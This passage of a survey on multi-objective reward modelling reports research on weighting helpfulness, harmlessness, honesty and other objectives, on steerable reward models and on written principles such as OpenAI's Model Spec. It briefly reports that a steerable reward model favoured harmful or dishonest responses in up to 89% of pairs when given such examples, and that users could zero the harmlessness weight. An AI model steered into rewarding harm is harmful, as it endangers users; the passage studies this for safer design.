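On HelpSteer, the conflict rate correctly ranked the objectives by how much they traded off against helpfulness. Shorter answers were less helpful. At $w=0.1$ the policy averaged 41 words and scored 0.57 for helpfulness, while at $w=0.8$ it averaged 217 words and scored 0.70. Correctness did not conflict with helpfulness. The policy trained at $w=0.1$ beat the $w=0.8$ policy on both, so an adjustable weight would mainly have let deployers choose a worse model.

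On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that one policy could improve both objectives, but the second score fell at every weight. Much of the problem was repetition. One policy averaged 972 words per response, compared with 234 for the starting model. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same policies with a penalty for repetition, average length fell by 59% and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Compared with the starting model under the same penalty, helpfulness and honesty now both improved at every weight, as did helpfulness and instruction following, but truthfulness still fell. A developer who relied on the first scores might have offered a choice between helpfulness and honesty when the main fix needed was to reduce repetition.

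Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work for the human scores but not for GPT-4's. The two experiments also used different starting models and amounts of training, so the source of the scores may not explain the difference. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each policy only once and took all the evaluation scores from one reward model.

A low conflict rate can also hide an important conflict, because it counts every disagreement equally. For example, accuracy and reassurance might favour the same response on 97% of a dataset's pairs but different responses on the few about serious illness, where the tired user most needs the right balance.

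### Reusing policies between the trained weights

For objectives that do conflict, Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well a few trained policies can replace policies trained at other weights. They trained policies for helpfulness and harmlessness at six weights from 0 to 1, then tried to match policies trained directly at weights in between, either by using the policy with the nearest weight or by merging the two neighbouring policies.

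| Method | Average difference in helpfulness | Average difference in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of three policies | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Nearest of six policies | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Merging the two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Helpfulness scores spanned 10.7 points across the six trained policies and harm scores spanned 15.6, so merging was typically off by about a tenth of the range or less. Neither method reliably matched direct training at individual weights.

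However, direct training was itself an inconsistent standard for comparison. The policy trained at $w=0.9$ was less helpful and slightly more harmful than the one trained at 0.8, although the higher weight should at least have made it more helpful. The merged policy at 0.9 was much more helpful than the directly trained one and only slightly more harmful, yet its extra helpfulness counts as an error in the comparison. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

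### Training one model to follow the weight

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights in the prompt and also treats them as targets. The reward is the weighted sum, minus a penalty when the average scores, after rescaling, differ too much from the requested weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should therefore produce scores in roughly those proportions. Training continually adjusts the balance between the weighted sum and the penalty.

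They trained a Llama 2 model at eleven weights and compared methods by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of score combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. For humour and helpfulness, their model covered an area of 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separately trained policies and 6.1 for merged ones. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead was smaller, at 10.2 against 9.0 and 8.9. The separate policies had only five weights, which limits the area they could cover. Both the single model and the separate policies followed the order of the weights perfectly, so the single model's advantage was more in the quality and range of its trade-offs than in how well it followed the weights.

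Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, build the weight into the model's parameters. An adapter is a small set of additional parameters that a developer trains while the original model stays fixed. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter $D_k$ for each objective and uses

$$\theta(w)=\theta_0+\sum_k w_k\,D_k.$$

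LambdaMix resembles ordinary merging but trains the adapters together. At each step, the same weights set the mixture that generates the responses and the reward that scores them, so every mixture is trained on its own responses. When the researchers varied only the mixture or only the reward during training, changing the weight barely affected the finished model's behavior.

One LambdaMix run used 32,000 training responses, while five separate policies used 160,000. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing LambdaMix's weight shifted average helpfulness by up to 1.93 points. The shift was 0.30 points for a model that received the weight only in its prompt, and no more than that for a version of He and colleagues' method adapted to the same training algorithm. The good results He and colleagues got with Llama 2 may therefore depend on the model or the training set-up.

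In another test, a larger Qwen model answered school mathematics problems under instructions such as a 40-word limit. As the weight on correctness rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and the share of instructions the model followed fell from 98% to 75%. Both averages moved in the expected direction with each increase in the weight.

Individual responses are less predictable. For a question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5, then rose to 7.8 at a weight of 1. A hospital that tests a setting on average scores would still need to check the prompts where a bad response could hurt someone. Karouzos and Aletras also recommend restricting which settings users can choose where tests find harmful responses, since a user could otherwise set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

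### The response that no weight selects

Suppose a model can write three responses to a prompt, and two rewards score them as follows.

| Response | First objective | Second objective | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is 0.5 or more, so C never has the highest weighted sum. But a deployer who needs at least 0.4 on both objectives would choose C, because it is the only response that qualifies.

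*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the problem geometrically. If the scores are points on a graph, choosing weights amounts to sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last available point. The line can touch points where the boundary bulges outwards, but never one in a dent, such as C, which lies below the straight line from A to B.

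A policy that wrote A half the time and B half the time would average 0.5 on both objectives. It would beat C on every measure in this section that uses average scores, although every response would score zero on one objective. The penalty that He and colleagues add doesn't prevent this, because it also applies to averages. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps some variety. If the starting model wrote A, B and C equally often, then with equal weights and $\beta=0.1$ the ideal policy would write C 23% of the time and A and B 38% each.

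Even when the trade-off curve has no dent, the weight can be hard to use. *SURF* (2026) points out that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced trade-offs. Suppose a fisherman can catch one fish or gather one log an hour. With a weight of 0.51 on logs, the best policy gathers wood all day, and with 0.49 it fishes all day. No weight makes a mixed day better than both extremes. In experiments on a game of this kind, policies trained on weighted sums were often dominated by one activity.

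A different rule can select C. The deployer could set a minimum for each objective, or rank responses by their weaker score. More generally, a developer could use the power mean

$$M_q(a,b)=\left(\frac{a^q+b^q}{2}\right)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $q$ falls, the lower score counts for more, until only the lower score matters. C wins when $q$ is below about 0.87.

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot to offer emotional support. A language model scored eight candidate responses for practical help and for warmth. Training then favoured the candidate with the highest weaker score, meaning the lower of its two scores, over the candidate with the lowest. On new conversations, the average weaker score rose from 0.37 to 0.64. But Tu and colleagues tested the chatbot only against models that had not had this training, so the experiment does not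 show how the rule compares with a weighted sum. The language model that scored the training candidates also judged the results.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) suggests constraints or strict priorities for requirements such as legality or privacy, because a weighted sum allows a large enough gain in user satisfaction to make up for any violation. Models can be harder to train with these rules. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear ways of combining objectives were promising in theory but failed in practice, in one case because the training signal became too noisy.

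### What a weight of 0.5 means

The scale of a reward is arbitrary, so equal weights need not mean equal importance. Multiplying the first reward by $c$ has the same effect as changing its weight from $w$ to

$$\frac{cw}{cw+1-w}.$$

If $c=3$, a nominal weight of 0.5 acts like 0.75.

The scale of Bradley-Terry rewards reflects how much raters agree. Suppose 90% of raters find the candid answer to the tired user more accurate, a reward gap of 2.2, and 73% find the other answer more reassuring, a gap of 0.99. The candid answer scores higher overall whenever accuracy has a weight above 0.31. If 99% had agreed about accuracy, the threshold would be 0.18, even though accuracy would matter no more to the user.

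Developers often rescale the rewards, which changes the meaning of the weight again. Karouzos and Aletras divide each reward by its spread among the eight responses to a prompt. If those responses are almost equally safe, this magnifies small differences in safety. Rescaling improved the range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness on all four models tested, but worsened the range on both models tested on rewriting comments to protect privacy. He et al. rescale rewards so that an average score becomes 1. A requested weight of 0.5 then corresponds to a target one standard deviation below average, but the weighted sum still pushes the score up.

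Each component is also a pooled reward. Changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness does not help the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, because other people's preferences already outweigh theirs in the helpfulness reward.

Finally, few deployers know which weight they need. A hospital may want rigorous answers but not know whether that means a weight of 0.6 or 0.9, and the right number could change when the developer retrains a reward model. The hospital would have to try several settings on its own cases and compare the responses.

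### Setting the trade-off with examples

If a deployer has to compare responses anyway, a reward model could learn directly from those comparisons. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that reads a few example comparisons along with each response it scores. The deployer can steer it by changing the examples, without changing its parameters.

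For each response the model outputs a score $u$ and a measure of confidence. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores gives $\mu=\sigma(u_a-u_b)$, the predicted chance that someone with the preferences shown in the examples would choose $a$ over $b$. The confidence values determine how narrowly the model's predicted range of probabilities is concentrated around $\mu$. Training rewards correct predictions but penalises departures from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. With the settings Hong and colleagues chose, the ideal prediction for a training pair is 92% after one example and 99.4% after sixteen, so the model's predictions should be less certain when it has few examples.

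On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the steerable model's average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preference dataset scored 70.2% without any examples. The steerable model therefore needed dozens of examples to match the ordinary one on standard preferences, but it can also follow unusual ones. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, it preferred the same kind of response in up to 89% of new pairs. A developer who offers this control would need to check the examples deployers supply.

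Changing the mix of examples works somewhat like adjusting a weight. In a test on moral dilemmas, the researchers reversed the preference in a share of the examples and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference. With 64 examples, that rate differed from the share of reversed examples by 7.6 percentage points on average. Another test mixed examples where the model should answer with examples where it should refuse. More examples of answering made the reward model better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. The larger of two versions could be highly accurate at both with little trade-off, probably because harmless and malicious prompts are easy to tell apart.

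The mixture of examples is ambiguous in the same way as pooled labels. If a hospital supplies seven examples that favour rigour and three that favour speed, it might want a 70–30 balance everywhere, or it might want speed only for routine paperwork. In the second case, the reward model has to infer that condition from ten prompts.

The examples also adjust only the reward model, not the policy. A deployer can use the new scores to pick the best of several responses, but changing the policy requires more training. Hong and colleagues trained a policy this way for mathematics, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. It solved 53.8% of a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 50.4% for a policy rewarded by checking answers, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not train policies for different trade-offs, so it is still unclear whether a hospital and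 a start-up could each supply a few dozen comparisons and get noticeably different assistants.

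## Trade-offs written in words: reward models that follow stated principles

A hospital that can supply a few dozen comparisons could also write down what it wants. A written sentence can express a condition or a strict requirement, which a single numerical weight cannot. A doctor or lawyer can also read the sentence and object to it.

Suppose two employees of a company ask its assistant to "check this contract". One has ten minutes before a call with the supplier and needs a first skim. The other is signing this afternoon and needs a final review. The assistant could name the two most worrying clauses in three sentences, or it could go through all forty clauses and quote the wording behind each concern. The company might write an instruction for each situation:

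- First skim: "Prefer a response that takes a minute to read. Mention only problems serious enough to end the talks."
- Signing review: "Prefer a response that covers every obligation and deadline. Never leave out a liability to save space."

A reward model that follows such instructions should prefer the short response under the first and the thorough one under the second, without being retrained.

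### A reward model that reads its criteria

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba language model. The reward model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning about how well each response follows the principle, and gives each one a score and a rank.

The researchers put together 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. Language models wrote responses that tried to follow a given principle. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking that enough of the four models supported. This produced about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairwise comparisons, and no person checked them.

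RewardAnything learned from these examples by reinforcement learning. Its own reward was

$$r = 0.15\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\,r_{\text{accuracy}},$$

where the first term covers matters such as readable output and the second compares its verdict with the judges' consensus. Serious mistakes cost more. If the judges scored three responses 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two loses more reward than swapping the last two.

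Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on RABench, a benchmark they built from the other 50 principles. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both approved. They also used the hard part of RM-Bench, in which a short correct answer is compared with a longer, better formatted wrong one. For that test, they gave the model a principle that put accuracy above style and length.

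| Model | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RABench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 84.4% | 81.9% |

The RM-Bench result suggests that a written instruction can correct a bias towards long answers that an ordinary reward model learns from its comparisons. Reinforcement learning also mattered. When the researchers instead trained the same model to imitate the judges' verdicts, it scored only 62.3% on RABench, worse than before any training.

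RABench is a weaker test of following principles than it appears. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles still got 67.4% of pairs right. Both responses in a pair were attempts to follow the same principle, so responses from more capable models probably tended to win whatever the principle was. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also helped determine the correct answers, which should raise their own scores, and RewardAnything was trained on verdicts produced in much the same way.

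### Training a policy from one written principle

Yu and colleagues then used RewardAnything to change how another copy of Qwen3-8B handled sensitive requests. They wrote one principle with several goals in order of priority. The model should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and offer an alternative when it declined, which it should do gently. They trained the model by reinforcement learning with this principle and 2,000 prompts, without collecting new comparisons.

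The trained model wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original and still refused most unsafe ones. More of its refusals were kind and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also judged its general writing better than that of the original model and of a model trained with the Skywork reward. The Skywork reward model was trained on fixed comparisons to recognise good responses in general, which did little to make it favour gentle refusals specifically.

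The 173,000 comparisons behind RewardAnything still affect how it applies a written principle. When the principle asks for a gentle response, the reward model scores gentleness by a standard it learned from four language models' verdicts. The company with the contracts would be relying on the same four models' standard for what counts as a "serious" problem.

The experiment also produced one policy for one principle. To switch between a skim and a review before signing, a policy would need to be given the instruction itself and be trained on both kinds of request, much as models learn to follow an effort setting.

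### Pairs whose ranking reverses

A stricter test uses pairs for which a general sense of quality is no help. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split a judgment into two steps: choosing the context and judging within it. Let $\Delta_z$ be the gap in reward between two responses in context $z$. If $p(z\mid x)$ is the chance that someone who writes prompt $x$ is in that context, the overall gap is

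$$\Delta(x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\Delta_z.$$

Now suppose the true context is $c$ and the model assumes $\hat c$. Writing $\hat\Delta$ for the model's estimates, the error is limited by

$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|\;\le\;\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|.$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it had the right context. The second is how much its estimate changes when it uses the wrong one. Suppose the thorough contract review is worth 2 points more than the short one before signing. The model estimates this difference as 1.5 for a signing review and −1 for a skim. If it mistakes the signing review for a skim, its error is 3, with 0.5 from the first term and 2.5 from the second. More accurate estimates for signing reviews would not help, because the model is applying the wrong standard. Stating the context would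 cut the error to 0.5.

Separating the contexts also lets the developer choose how to combine them. As in the Pell Grant example, if four in five contract requests are for a skim, a pooled reward would favour the short response, however much the thorough one matters before signing. With a separate reward gap between the two responses for each context, the developer could average the gaps instead, provided a unit of reward means the same in both contexts.

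To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition and history suits a nutrition class, and one about sales suits a business competition. Because the right response switches with the context, a reward model that ignores the context can only be right half the time. In a check of 100 examples of each type, people agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

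Some contexts state the criterion directly ("uses verified nutritional facts") and others only describe the situation.

| Model | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on reversing pairs | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Reward models that hadn't been trained on similar examples did much better when given an explicit criterion. "I'm signing this afternoon" only describes a situation, so the model has to infer that completeness now matters more than length. The company's two instructions name the criterion directly. Training on similar examples nearly eliminated the difference, though the same language model wrote both the training and test examples.

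Models could also ignore an instruction that contradicted their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues added a note to ordinary comparisons, asking for bad examples and telling the model to rate poor responses higher. A model that obeyed would almost always choose the response people had rejected. On one dataset, the small Llama 3 Instruct model still chose the response people had preferred 86.5% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 30.9% of the time. A company is unlikely to ask for bad answers, but it may well ask for a response most raters would mark down, such as a contract review that leaves out minor problems.

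### Does the reward model notice what the user asked for?

Users often put the context in the request itself. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models account for it. Each of its 1,097 cases has four responses to the same task, written with different formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a request to fit each response. When the task was to define armed robbery, one request was for a precise legal definition and another was for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases, which should not change how a reward model ranks the responses.

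Each response is the right choice for one of the four requests, so a reward model with one fixed ranking would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best of four a quarter of the time. Its ranking would also never change with the wording, so consistency is useful only if the model is also accurate.

| Reward model | Pairs right | Best of four found | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
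| Any fixed ranking | 50.0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Skywork V2 (8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |

All 24 reward models picked the best response less than half the time. The much larger language models did no better than Skywork's ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, and their rankings changed far more with the wording. If a reward model were this sensitive to wording with the two contract instructions, replacing "takes a minute to read" with "readable in sixty seconds" could change how it ranks the responses.

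RewardAnything was not among the models tested, and it ranks whole lists of responses, so it still needs to be tested with reworded principles. Its training may, however, have made it more stable than a general model that only receives a prompt.

Reward models may do better than these scores suggest when responses differ more clearly. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct in all four responses, so the responses differed only in style. A language model decided which request each response suited, and Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the cases by hand. They did not train policies on the scores, so it is unclear how much a reward model that misses half of these distinctions would harm the finished assistant.

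### Stating a value or showing examples of it

Reward models sometimes miss written demands, but examples can also fail to convey what someone wants, because several explanations can fit the same set of examples. If an employee always chooses contract reviews that are both thorough and formally written, those choices do not show whether the employee would give up formality to keep the thoroughness.

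In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with an experiment that paired values, such as avoiding harm or correcting past errors, with surface preferences, such as formal or informal language. They drew the values from the work of the moral philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Crowdworkers helped select surface preferences that people regard as shallow and for which neither option is obviously better.

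In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools for analysing contract data. One avoids harming the people involved and adapts to the user, while the other corrects its past errors and always works the same way. The user always picks the first. The test then swaps the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm no longer adapts and the other one does. A model has to predict which tool the user would choose, and the benchmark counts how often its prediction follows the value (avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature (adapting to the user).

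Across about 105,000 predictions, the nine models followed the value 30% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 40%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. The larger model in a family usually did slightly worse than the smaller one. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

The rate was almost the same after 5 examples (31%) as after 40 (30%). This is expected, because both explanations predict every choice in the examples equally well, so the model's conclusion depends on its prior assumptions about people. More examples would help only if the value and the surface feature predicted different choices in some of them.

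For the same reason, 30% is not an error rate. The user in the examples might really care about adaptive software. None of the human checks asked people to make this inference, so there is no human rate for comparison. The experiment does show that these models tended to assume people choose by surface features when the examples left the question open.

Telling the models to follow the underlying value, without naming it, raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, probably because their reasoning kept mentioning the surface features. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were involved, they were good at matching options to values, as people had been. Their main difficulty was working out which value lay behind the choices, and stating the value in writing removes that step.

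The two approaches also work together. Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo up to 32 of a simulated user's choices and asked it to write a profile of them. With no profile, their trained reward model predicted the user's other choices 52.8% of the time. A profile written from two choices raised this to 63.7%, and one written from 32 raised it to 76.2%, close to the 80.3% achieved with the true profile. These choices covered many subjects, so they did not tie one value to one surface feature. A written profile also lets the user catch mistakes, as the employee could by reading "prefers formal language" and crossing it out.

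### Who writes the words

A deployer's instructions apply within limits the model's developer has set. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, contains fixed rules and a larger set of defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the fixed rules mostly forbid things, such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Users and deployers cannot override these rules.

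Defaults for tone and style can adapt to the situation without anyone asking, but defaults for truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. A company could therefore make short contract reviews the default in its product and let an employee who is about to sign ask for a longer one.

The document settles some conflicts in advance. It tells the model to be warm but not to tell white lies, even to the tired user who might prefer reassurance. It is less definite about speed versus rigour. For agents, it lists considerations such as avoiding irreversible actions, which the model must balance against finishing the task quickly and well. It gives no weights, so the model has to judge each case.

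Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, many more have commented on it, and a group from several departments approves changes. OpenAI argues that more capable models will still need such a document because, on ethical questions, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." It also says its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. The Model Spec states a goal but does not specify how to train models to reach it, so even a clear sentence in it does not guarantee that the reward will match it.

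OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

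The 80% figure depends on the language model as well as the Model Spec. As OpenAI points out, the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. Having it rank the responses without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributed.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Rules with more authority were less likely to change. Participants did not see the final proposals or weigh one principle against another. As raters, they supplied evidence about public opinion, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

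Anthropic has also published a list of principles, which it calls a constitution. A language model used an early version of the list to judge responses in place of human raters. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that the model drew one principle for each comparison rather than using them all together.

As with the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the mix of principles then sets trade-off weights that nobody chose. Suppose three of the principles that bear on the contract request favour the thorough response and two favour the short one. If each is equally likely to come up, the thorough response wins 60% of the judgments. Adding a reworded copy of one of the brevity principles would make the split even, although it adds no new idea.

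A later project, Collective Constitutional AI, took its principles from users instead of the developer. A longer list with more authors still needs a way to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict.

### What the principles leave undecided

Buyl and colleagues measured how often stated principles fail to settle which of two responses is better. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI and had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. It shows conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. Whoever judges the pair has discretion when there is conflict or indifference.

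Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Those pairs reveal a rater's priorities. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight $w_c$ and fitted

$$P(\text{rater sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \sigma\big(w_c-w_{c'}\big),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model applied to principles in place of responses. A company could calculate these weights from its own staff's choices and compare them with the priorities in its written instructions.

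When the principles agreed on which response was better, raters still chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that written principles can differ considerably from the ones raters enforce.

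Both descriptions seem too harsh for these raters, who never received the 21 principles. Anthropic had mostly let them decide for themselves what was harmful. GPT-4o determined what counted as consensus, which explains why it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time when asked for its own preference. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. The verdict therefore depends partly on which language model interprets the principles, even though all of them can read the same words.

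Buyl and colleagues also found that a policy may not adopt the priorities of the reward model used to train it. A Llama reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons went against the consensus 21.8% of the time, somewhat less often than the raters did. A Llama policy trained with reinforcement learning did so 67.3% of the time when asked to choose between two responses, almost the same as before that training (66.1%). Choosing between responses is a different skill from writing them, so the policy's own answers may have improved even though its choices did not.

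More detailed principles would reduce conflict but leave more cases that no principle covers. For example, the company's signing instruction requires every obligation and deadline but doesn't specify what to do with a clause that two lawyers would read differently.

### Standards for a role instead of pooled preferences

Discretion would matter less if everyone agreed on the assistant's job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Developers would then align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with the preferences of any user or group.

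They argue that a rater who judges how well a response follows an instruction is applying a standard, as a driving examiner does, rather than reporting what would make the rater's own life better. Training on such judgments already teaches a model something about the standards of its role, even if developers describe the result as human preferences. People also form preferences from their values and circumstances, so a preference expressed in one setting may not apply in another.

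Pooling preferences can then measure the wrong thing. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The survey measures enjoyment well, but it is poor evidence of whether the model should generate the stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, which counting users' preferences would not give them.

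The best-known argument for pooling is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, follow the standard axioms for maximising expected utility, and that everyone shares the same beliefs about the world. If the system must also respect every unanimous preference, its utility has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(x).$$

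Tan and colleagues reject the assumptions because people often cannot rank two options, and there may be no common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's. The theorem also does not determine the weights, so someone has to justify them on other grounds. Tan and colleagues do accept a single reward for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort.

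Their ideal assistant recognises that it may not know what a person wants, acknowledges when a choice is hard, and leaves the decision to the person. It also refuses to harm others on the user's behalf. Such an assistant might explain to the employee what the contract would require of the company, without deciding whether the company should sign.

People may not agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the standards people would accept if they negotiated, and that people should find it easier to agree on rules than on how to rank every outcome. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own version. But someone has to work out what people would have agreed to, and a developer who does so has at least as much discretion as one who pools their ratings. Agreement is even harder to reach on systems that impose serious burdens on others,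 because those who benefit have less reason to negotiate.

Raters can also disagree about what an assistant's role requires. If 73 think a good assistant is candid with the tired user and 27 think it is reassuring, their judgments still have to be aggregated. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, since they often know more about it. That is a reasonable rule, but it is still an aggregation rule, and people can dispute who is most affected.

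A role can also be too broad to settle a trade-off. The people affected by an assistant that reviews contracts might agree that it must never invent a clause and must say which parts it did not examine. A one-minute skim and a full review before signing could both meet that standard, so the employee or the company would still have to tell the assistant which one they need.
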